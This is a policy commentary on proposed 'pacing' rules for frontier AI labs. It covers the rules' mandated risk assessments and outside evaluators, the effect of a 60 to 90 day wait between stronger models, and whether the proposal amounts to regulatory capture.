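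The companies now use the word "pacing", which Axios calls more anodyne than "pausing". It is also vaguer, since it can describe anything from a brief delay to a long halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a global pause in June. By November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a general pause and proposed narrower legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

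A wait of that length would slow a lab down noticeably. If a lab produces a much stronger model every six months and can do nothing useful during the wait, the cycle lengthens to eight or nine months and progress slows by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller, because people could keep working with older models. The wait would be long enough for some kinds of checking, since METR's review of the pilot report took 69 days from the first official draft to publication. But labs would still have to start early on any safeguard that takes 18 months to build.

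David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by burdening smaller rivals. The criticism is partly fair for mandatory assessments and resident evaluators, because their costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent at one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens of this kind.

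The charge applies less to the waiting period, because a lab would have to wait only once it had a much stronger model. The rule would therefore delay the leaders first and give followers time to catch up. It could still favour the companies that proposed it if they had a say in which models count as much stronger, or if they could finish a new model just before it took effect. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by writing the test for a much stronger model into the law and letting evaluators whom no AI company pays decide which models meet it.
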